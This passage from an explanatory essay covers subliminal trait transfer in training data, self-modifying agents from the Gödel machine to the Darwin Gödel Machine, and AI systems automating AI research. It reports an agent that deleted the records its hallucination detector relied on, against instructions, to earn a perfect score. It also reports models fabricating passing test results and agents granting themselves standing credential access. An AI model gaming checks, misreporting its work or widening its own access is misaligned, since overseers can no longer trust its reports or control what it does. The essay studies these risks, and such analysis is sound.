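3. Software discarded every response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, trained on 10,000 of the remaining responses.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

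A Qwen model with 7 billion weights originally answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time. It was then trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, although a person reading the numbers would have seen no connection to wolves. After this training, it answered "wolf" up to 50.4% of the time with Qwen's standard opening instruction in its context. The figure reached 97.9% when the instruction called it ChatGPT in both training and testing.

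Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Suppose a little training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ, and the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any input. In a simplified version of the mathematics,

student's movement in the direction of Δ ∝ |J × Δ|²

where J describes how much each weight affects the output on that input. A square cannot be negative, so imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's new trait, even when the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts with different weights, this guarantee no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights.

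### Does the effect need a shared starting point?

Later experiments showed that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column covers only the students that beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect.

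| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in preference among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
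| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40–92% of the original effect, and OLMo students showed 5–36%.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the wolf preference fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction that had been present in training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that training all the weights typically prevents subliminal learning, while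 methods that restrict how far a model can change strengthen it. Training all the weights is not a reliable defence, however, because Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small Pythia model trained this way.

Some traits transfer more easily than others. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) links this to steering, a technique that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Preferences that researchers could not produce by steering, such as a love of raccoons, did not transfer through training data either. A student may also acquire a trait that is similar but not identical to its teacher's, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found with 30 colour preferences. A developer who tested only for the teacher's trait could miss the change.

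### What data screening can miss

Screening works best on faults that a reader or program can recognise in a single document, but it can miss even these. After NVIDIA had started training Nemotron 3 Nano, it found that its quality filters had given high scores to some uninformative translations, including advertisements. For a later project, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), automated checks covered synthetic translations into Indian languages, but people reviewed only samples. Human review of every document is impractical with billions of tokens.

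Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Reading the data more carefully would not solve this problem if each document is harmless by itself and the misaligned trait lies in a statistical pattern across thousands of them.

Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, can pass on a trait even when the teacher writes none of the training text. In one common form, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues screened the text for the target animal and related words, and found that this method transferred preferences more consistently than number lists did, and with less training. Removing animal names from the teacher's probabilities greatly reduced the effect, but some of it remained when the teacher and student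 were versions of the same model.

Subliminal learning through number lists is still a laboratory result. Developers do not normally train models on random numbers from a teacher with a planted obsession, and the replications mostly transferred harmless preferences between small models. The distillation results are more relevant to successor models because developers already use distillation to train one model from another. A successor that starts with fresh random weights should be less exposed to these effects than one that starts as a copy of its teacher.

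## Programs that rewrite their own code

Training data changes a model's weights, which people can't read the way they read a program. An AI system can also change itself by editing ordinary code, and people can compare the old and new versions line by line. Such edits can make an agent much better or much worse without changing its weights.

A system that edits its own code needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep. It could require a proof that an edit is an improvement, or it could score the edited version on some tasks.

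### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The design is theoretical and is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software that people write. One works on the task, such as controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it may assume. These describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever people know about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. They also define a utility function, a formula for how well the machine is doing. A typical one is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

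u = expected value of [r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

where r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the end of the machine's life.

The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. A rewrite goes ahead only when a proof ends in a statement of this form:

u(switch to the new code) > u(keep running the current code)

The searcher can extend a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or stating a fact it has read from its own memory, so it can't add an invalid line. Once it has the proof, the new code takes control and may replace everything else, including the proof searcher.

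"Keep running the current code" includes continuing to search for something better. Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. A candidate rewrite would take one hour to install, earn 12 points an hour and delete the proof searcher. Switching would yield 12 × 99 = 1,188 points, more than the 1,000 points from never changing. But suppose the axioms also imply that ten more hours of searching would find a rewrite that earns 15 points an hour. Waiting would then yield 100 + 15 × 89 = 1,435 points, so the required statement is false and the machine keeps searching. On this basis, Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for an alternative, provided the axioms don't contradict one another.

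The machine uses its current utility function to evaluate every rewrite, including one that would replace that function. It would therefore adopt a new goal only if doing so served the old one. This protects well against gradual drift, but it does not correct a goal that was wrong from the start. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward, and a short proof shows that the machine should abandon a lengthy set-up phase and start pressing. The proof would be just as valid if the designers had meant the reward to encourage something else.

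The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber points out that doubling a subroutine's speed will usually be worth the brief effort of installing the change, and the machine can prove this without calculating the exact benefit. Most changes to a modern agent are harder to prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running software tests, which might help one model and confuse another. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would let a machine prove in advance which will happen.

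### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) identified a deeper problem with the proof rule. A program that acts only on proofs generally can't prove that a successor that reasons the same way is trustworthy. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb formulated in 1955.

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Let P be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem is:

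If T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T can prove P.

T can prove the statement in quotation marks only for claims that T could prove anyway, even though the statement looks harmless because a proof is meant to establish that its conclusion is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes the consequence that a proof system can't rely on its own proofs being correct except where it can already prove the result.

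The problem appears when P is a false statement such as "1 + 1 = 3". T can disprove P, so if T could also prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it could prove that P is not provable. Every statement is provable in a system that contains a contradiction, so proving that P is unprovable would prove that T is consistent. Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if T is consistent, it can't prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

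The proof of the theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that T proves "if P is provable, then P is true", and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P is true".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then T can prove that P is true if L is provable, because that is what L means. T can also check the proof of L, so it can prove that L is provable. Combining these, T can prove P.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
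3. By assumption, T also proves that P is true if P is provable. It follows that if L is provable, then P is true.
4. This conclusion is L itself, so T has now proved L.
5. T can therefore prove that L is provable, and with L this gives P.

P does not have to be about numbers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason once an agent can reason about self-referential sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper offers two alternatives that avoid the problem.

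### Why a parent program can't vouch for its successor

Suppose a program that runs a chemical plant is about to hand over to a faster version of itself. Both programs act only after proving in a formal system, T, that an action is safe. Before the handover, the original program has to prove that whatever its successor does will be safe.

By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove this:

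The successor will open valve 7 only if T proves that opening valve 7 is safe.

To conclude that the successor will open valve 7 only when that is safe, the parent also needs this:

If T proves that opening valve 7 is safe, then opening valve 7 is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove the second statement only if it can already prove that opening valve 7 is safe. If the parent has such a proof, it doesn't need the successor's judgement. If no such proof exists, the parent can't rule out that the successor will find a faulty one, because that would require T to prove its own reliability. To approve the successor in advance, the parent would have to prove that every action the successor might take is safe, even in situations the parent has never met, which would leave little reason to build the successor.

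*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a program that leaves its reasoning unchanged has the same difficulty with its own future proofs. The difficulty therefore does not come from the successor's greater ability.

The result shows only that a consistent program can't prove, in its own logic, that everything its logic proves is true. It doesn't show that the successor's proofs are wrong or that handing over control would be dangerous, and it doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular proof. If the successor submits its finished proof about valve 7, the parent can check it line by line and will then have a proof of its own. A separate proof checker can do the same. However, the checker has to stay in place, with the power to block each action, for as long as the successor runs.

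The Gödel machine has the same problem, even though it looks for proofs of higher utility rather than safety. The value of a rewrite often depends on what the new code will later prove and do, so the machine may need to show that those later proofs are reliable. Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it affects. This is true once the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem helps explain why it may never find one.

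### Replies to the self-trust problem

One way round the theorem is for each successor to use a weaker logic than its parent. Let T₀ be the starting system, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After 100 handovers, the current program reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Later programs could still be faster and better informed, and a slightly weaker logic might not affect any practical decision. But a design in which the logic can only get weaker is poorly suited to open-ended self-improvement.

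*Paradoxes of rational agency* reduces what the parent has to establish by adding a notion of assertibility. A statement is assertible, roughly, if the system has grounds to assert it, which is a weaker condition than the statement being true. This handles cases where one agent relies on a particular judgement made by another. Self-modification is harder, because the parent must approve every judgement the successor might make. The paper suggests letting the successor think but not act, so that the problem is again one of relying on individual judgements. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

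Other replies to the obstacle do not require certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Suppose one of two roads is blocked, and a delivery program has no information about which. If it picks a road now, it has a 50% chance of getting through. If it builds a successor that will see a traffic report before choosing, the chance might be 95%. The higher chance is reason enough to build the successor, even without a proof that the successor's reasoning is always right. Demski and colleagues work out basic conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next.

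A system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities can still run into paradoxes. If it knows its own probabilities exactly, the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 1" leads to a contradiction whatever probability the system assigns. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that such a system can be consistent if it knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses a related procedure, which estimates quantities from informal arguments and revises its estimates when better arguments appear. If this procedure learned that a good argument for some conclusion existed, it could change its estimate without seeing the argument. According to the paper, such a procedure could plausibly trust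 itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply.

Probabilistic trust is weaker than proof. If each modification carries a small risk of losing the goal, that risk builds up over many modifications, as small error rates do over the steps of a long task.

Fallenstein and Soares named the wider problem Vingean reflection in 2015, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A program that builds a more capable successor can't predict the successor's decisions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as capable. It has to reason about the successor in general terms, as a beginner can expect a chess champion to win without knowing the champion's moves. A program that tries to do this by proof alone runs into the self-trust obstacle.

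A more practical objection is that today's AI systems don't work this way. A language model that edits a program doesn't first prove the edit safe, so Löb's theorem doesn't constrain it. But it also lacks the guarantee that made the proof rule attractive. It needs other evidence that the new version is better, which in practice is a test score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues built the best-known system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Like the Gödel machine, it rewrites its own code, but it replaces the proof with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring.

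It began with one simple coding agent, powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. The editing tool could only replace a whole file at a time. The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent:

1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
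3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. Software tests the new agent, on 10 tasks at first and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. A low score only makes it less likely to become a parent. The chance of selection is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

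where n is the number of working agents it has already produced. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the system has explored less. Suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 50% and has no children, one that scores 50% and has four, and one that scores 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.5, 0.1 and about 0.05, so the software picks them about 77%, 15% and 7% of the time.

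The archive matters because useful changes don't always help immediately. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A rule that required improvement at every step would have discarded them, and a Gödel machine would have had to predict that they would lead to something better.

The score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, rose from 20% for the original agent to 50% for the best one. The system had given itself finer editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

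The Polyglot result also shows how a test score can overstate the winning agent's improvement. The score rose 24 points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 tasks used to choose between agents, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. When a system picks the best of many candidates on a small set of tasks, part of the winner's lead is luck or a good fit to those particular tasks.

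### How much of the gain came from self-improvement?

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so the editor did not improve along with the agents. In another, the software always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The third kept no archive and always built on the most recent working agent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
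|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version with a fixed editor gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the editor itself to get better, although the fixed version levelled off earlier. The comparison is slightly uneven, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run with a fixed editor or without an archive cost about $10,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

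Without an archive, the system barely improved. A bad edit became the starting point for everything that followed. Bad edits were common. Even in the full system, only 51% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still do basic code editing. When the original agent made every edit, only 32.5% could, which is some evidence that agents that get better at coding also get better at modifying themselves.

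Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, beat the original agent by only about one percentage point with either of two Claude models. Some of its changes may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models may make some of the software around the model unnecessary.

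### When an agent defeated its own test

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported running software tests that it had never run, and made up results showing that they had all passed. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could fix this. They scored each agent on how rarely it falsely reported using a tool, and ran the system for 150 rounds.

One agent earned a perfect score after two modifications without solving the problem. It removed the records that the detector used to find invented results, despite an instruction to leave those records alone. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with changes that did reduce the invented results.

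The researchers hid the scoring code while the agents modified themselves. The agents cheated more often when they could see it. But hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on records that the agent's own software produced, and an agent could edit those records without changing the scoring code.

The main coding experiments were better protected in this respect because software outside the agent ran the final tests. However, the o1 model that proposed improvements saw the hidden tests for failed tasks, so answers could have leaked into the new code. Zhang and colleagues checked the records and modifications and found no sign of such leaks, nor any harmful or malicious behaviour. But they warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, self-improvement could worsen misalignment over successive generations.

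### Between a proof and a benchmark score

Test scores are noisy. An agent that solves half of all possible tasks will typically score anywhere from about 43% to 57% on a sample of 60, so a worthless edit can easily look like an improvement. The risk grows as the system tests more edits. If it tests 80 worthless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has a 98% chance of accepting at least one.

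*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that accepts a change only with a statistical certificate of improvement, which is stricter than relying on a raw score but less demanding than requiring a proof. The system limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes instead of for each one. In the example, a simple way to keep the total risk below 5% would be to allow each of the 80 edits only a 0.0625% chance of error. The system also proposes and confirms changes in separate stages, so that a change doesn't pass merely because the system tuned it to the evidence that suggested it.

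Stricter rules require more testing and reject more real improvements. Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off in controlled experiments. The certificate also covers only the objective that people specified. An agent that had tampered with the records used to calculate its score could also earn a certificate.

### What people kept fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its tools, instructions and working methods, but it could not change the weights of the underlying models or the software that maintained the archive and picked parents. People chose the benchmark, and the system could not replace it with an easier one. Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits and restricted network access.

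No person approved individual changes, but the researchers monitored the runs and recorded every edit. Each round also ended with a test that the agent hadn't written, on problems from outside the system, so this was not strictly a closed reasoning loop.

Zhang and colleagues treat some of these limits as temporary. They suggest that future versions could edit the software that selects parents, or even retrain the underlying model. They also suggest including an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and stop it, which resembles the proposal in *Paradoxes of rational agency* to put some code off limits.

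### Systems that edit their own improvement process

Since then, researchers have let agents change more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while it works on a task. It also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own, so an agent with a mediocre score can be a good parent if its descendants do well.

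Not all of the newer systems are more permissive. A-Evolve, in the version tested in *Beneath the Surface* (2026), always modifies its highest-scoring agent and keeps a change only if the new version beats its parent on a separate set of tasks. A model also reviews the agent's behaviour and suggests fixes, but its assessment doesn't affect whether a change is kept. However, requiring each new version to beat its parent rules out the kind of temporary setback that helped the Darwin Gödel Machine.

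A benchmark score may not show whether a program's changes to its own code are safe. *Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes how A-Evolve detected that an agent kept failing because it wasn't logged in to a service, and built a tool that stores access credentials and supplies them automatically. A programmer might reasonably have made the same repair, but it also gives every later version of the agent standing access to the service. A benchmark that counts completed tasks would reward the repair and not penalize the added access.

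*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent got better at modifying itself only by getting better at coding. A hyperagent can directly rewrite the part of itself that designs later agents, so the approach can work on tasks other than programming. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), a supervising agent edits the improvement procedure between rounds. It can change how the system selects candidates, rewrite the goal for the next session, or alter how evaluation results appear to the agent that reads them. If the supervising agent summarises a bad result too favourably, the next round will start from inaccurate information even though the original test was sound.

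*FreeEvolve* (2026) removes the prescribed loop and lets its agent decide how to run a series of improvements. The agent also learns from the outcomes of earlier series. In four test environments, it matched or beat methods designed by people. All the models involved were versions of Claude, including those that played the users and judges, so some of the feedback may have missed the same problems the agent missed.

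A program that edits its own improvement process still can't compute anything that an ordinary program couldn't. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that a single fixed program with the same outside resources could simulate an entire series of self-modifications, including changes to the proof searcher in a Gödel machine. This limit applies only to what is computable in principle, so it can't be used to predict how quickly a system could improve or how much harm it could do.

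Some systems now train models as well as editing code. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes an agent that runs reinforcement learning experiments on another model, compares the results and builds on the best. On a software task with a nine-billion-weight model, it scored 4.39 points higher than a human-engineered training method. The agent can also rewrite its diagnostic tools when they seem inadequate. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a single validation score can hide what is going wrong. The self-rewarded training runs that collapsed while their reward rose support this reasoning. But an agent that designs its own diagnostics could also choose ones that miss its mistakes, so it still needs a final test that it can't edit.

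*RSI-Prime* (2026) trains models on complete records of such experiments to make them better at running the next ones. The skill of improving models is then stored in a model's weights, so comparing two versions of the code no longer shows what has changed.

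## AI systems that help build their successors

When an AI system trains a better one, the new system can train its own successor, and do it better. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outperformed the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one than any person could, and the better one could design another. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

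Good's argument is a reason to expect repeated improvement, but it doesn't show that the improvements would come faster and faster, because each might be harder to find than the last.

More recent versions of the argument require only AI that can do research as well as top human scientists. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought estimates that fewer than a hundred people may be driving the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with AI that matched them could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

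### The growth condition

In Davidson and colleagues' analysis, whether progress would speed up depends on a single number, r, which is how many times software performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software performance means how much AI work the same chips can do, and cumulative effort means all the research done so far. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort would double performance twice, making it four times as good.

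The effect of r on the pace of progress follows in four steps:

1. To double performance once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last.
3. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good does research twice as fast on the same chips.
4. The time for each doubling is therefore multiplied by

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

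With r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the improved system works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 11% less time. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 35% longer than the last. The boundary between speeding up and slowing down is r = 1, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1 in the worked example of error growth. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

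| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within about four years and seven months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall or some other limit would have to apply. Even at r = 0.7, the first few doublings could come much faster than they do with human researchers, because switching to automated research would itself speed up progress considerably.

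In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. That range covers both an explosion and a slowdown. It is hard to narrow because the evidence comes from decades in which the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, so their effects are hard to separate. Estimates of the resulting speed vary just as widely. Research based on interviews with AI researchers, cited in Transformer, estimated that the pace of progress could rise by a factor of two to 20. Davidson thinks it possible that capabilities could grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, within a year.

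### What could slow the loop

Computing power is an obvious limit. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a company can't run more experiments than its chips allow, however many automated researchers it has. Suppose that, for this reason, doubling software performance speeds up research by only 41% instead of 100%. With r = 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.26 times as long as the last (1.78 / 1.41), and progress would slow down. However, better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so nobody knows how tight this limit would be. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important constraint as others ease.

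Any step that AI can't speed up also limits how much faster the whole process can get, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI made 90% of research a hundred times faster and left the other 10% unchanged, research as a whole would be only about nine times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem with human review of code.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, argues in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. New chips need factories, and tests of robots or medicines take as long as the physical processes involved. This is a strong argument against unlimited growth, but a weaker one against a burst of progress in software alone, because software could improve a lot on existing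 chips and on tasks that a computer can score.

The value of r already reflects diminishing returns, but it may also fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. If r started at 1.2 and fell by a sixth, to 1, doubling times would stop getting shorter.

### How much AI research AI now does

Mint reports that some companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI contributes to better models, while others use it only when AI works towards that goal autonomously. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that the first kind has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next.

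*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports from internal figures that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily more progress. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation nonprofit METR, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, an eightfold rise would still mean that researchers' total output had more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

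Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. In one regular test, it has to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety research: how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. As a hypothetical example, suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% on a task, and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. The aim is to close as much of that 20-point gap as possible using only the weak supervisor. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the real gap in a week, equivalent to reaching 64.6% in this example. The agents designed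 every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap, equivalent to reaching 79.4%. Their work took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000 in computing.

But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 selection tasks, some of the success may have depended on the particular conditions the agents worked in.

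Research also requires deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models each session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, versus 51% for the best model of November 2025.

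The test favoured the models because the researchers had gone wrong at all of these moments. On a control set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers more than half the time only if they went wrong at over two-thirds of all decisions. The improvement between models is better evidence than the 64%, though the judge was also a Claude model and may share some of their preferences.

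A later measure covers more kinds of work. It uses a scale of automation developed by Epoch AI, a research group, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and no measured area was at level 5.

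OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure doesn't measure how much useful research the agents produced. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

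### Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

More automation doesn't necessarily speed up progress, and companies rarely let outsiders measure whether it does. METR got unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They tracked an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks, and they included unreleased Anthropic models.

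The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of AI and other causes simply add up, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

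These estimates are uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3. The figure dropped to 1.4 when the analysis included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

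Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain did not translate into higher model scores, perhaps because experiments still had to wait for chips or decisions. Alternatively, they may have overestimated the gain, as developers often do.

An intelligence explosion requires the time between performance doublings to keep shrinking. A single change from doubling every year to doubling every six months is not itself an explosion, because the doublings may remain evenly spaced afterward. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing and reported no sign of significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

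Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company did not think its models had reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that both can be true, because the system card assessed a single model while the declaration concerned the direction of the company's research.

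### What people still decide

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system disclosed by a company sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what OpenAI's coding agents write is high-level planning. At Anthropic, people also decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

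The loop is therefore not closed, but a person who knows an experiment only from Claude's summary of it is a weak external check.

Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that responsibility for building AI models may pass to AI so gradually that nobody could identify the last model built by humans.

### When development outruns review

Fast progress can be dangerous even if every model does what its developers intend, because it takes time to test a new model and prepare for what people might do with it. In the table above, with r = 1.2, a three-month safety review fits easily into the first doubling, takes up all of the seventh, and is still unfinished when the eighth ends. Rodriguez likewise argues that the current speed-up leaves less time to check each model before it starts helping to build the next.

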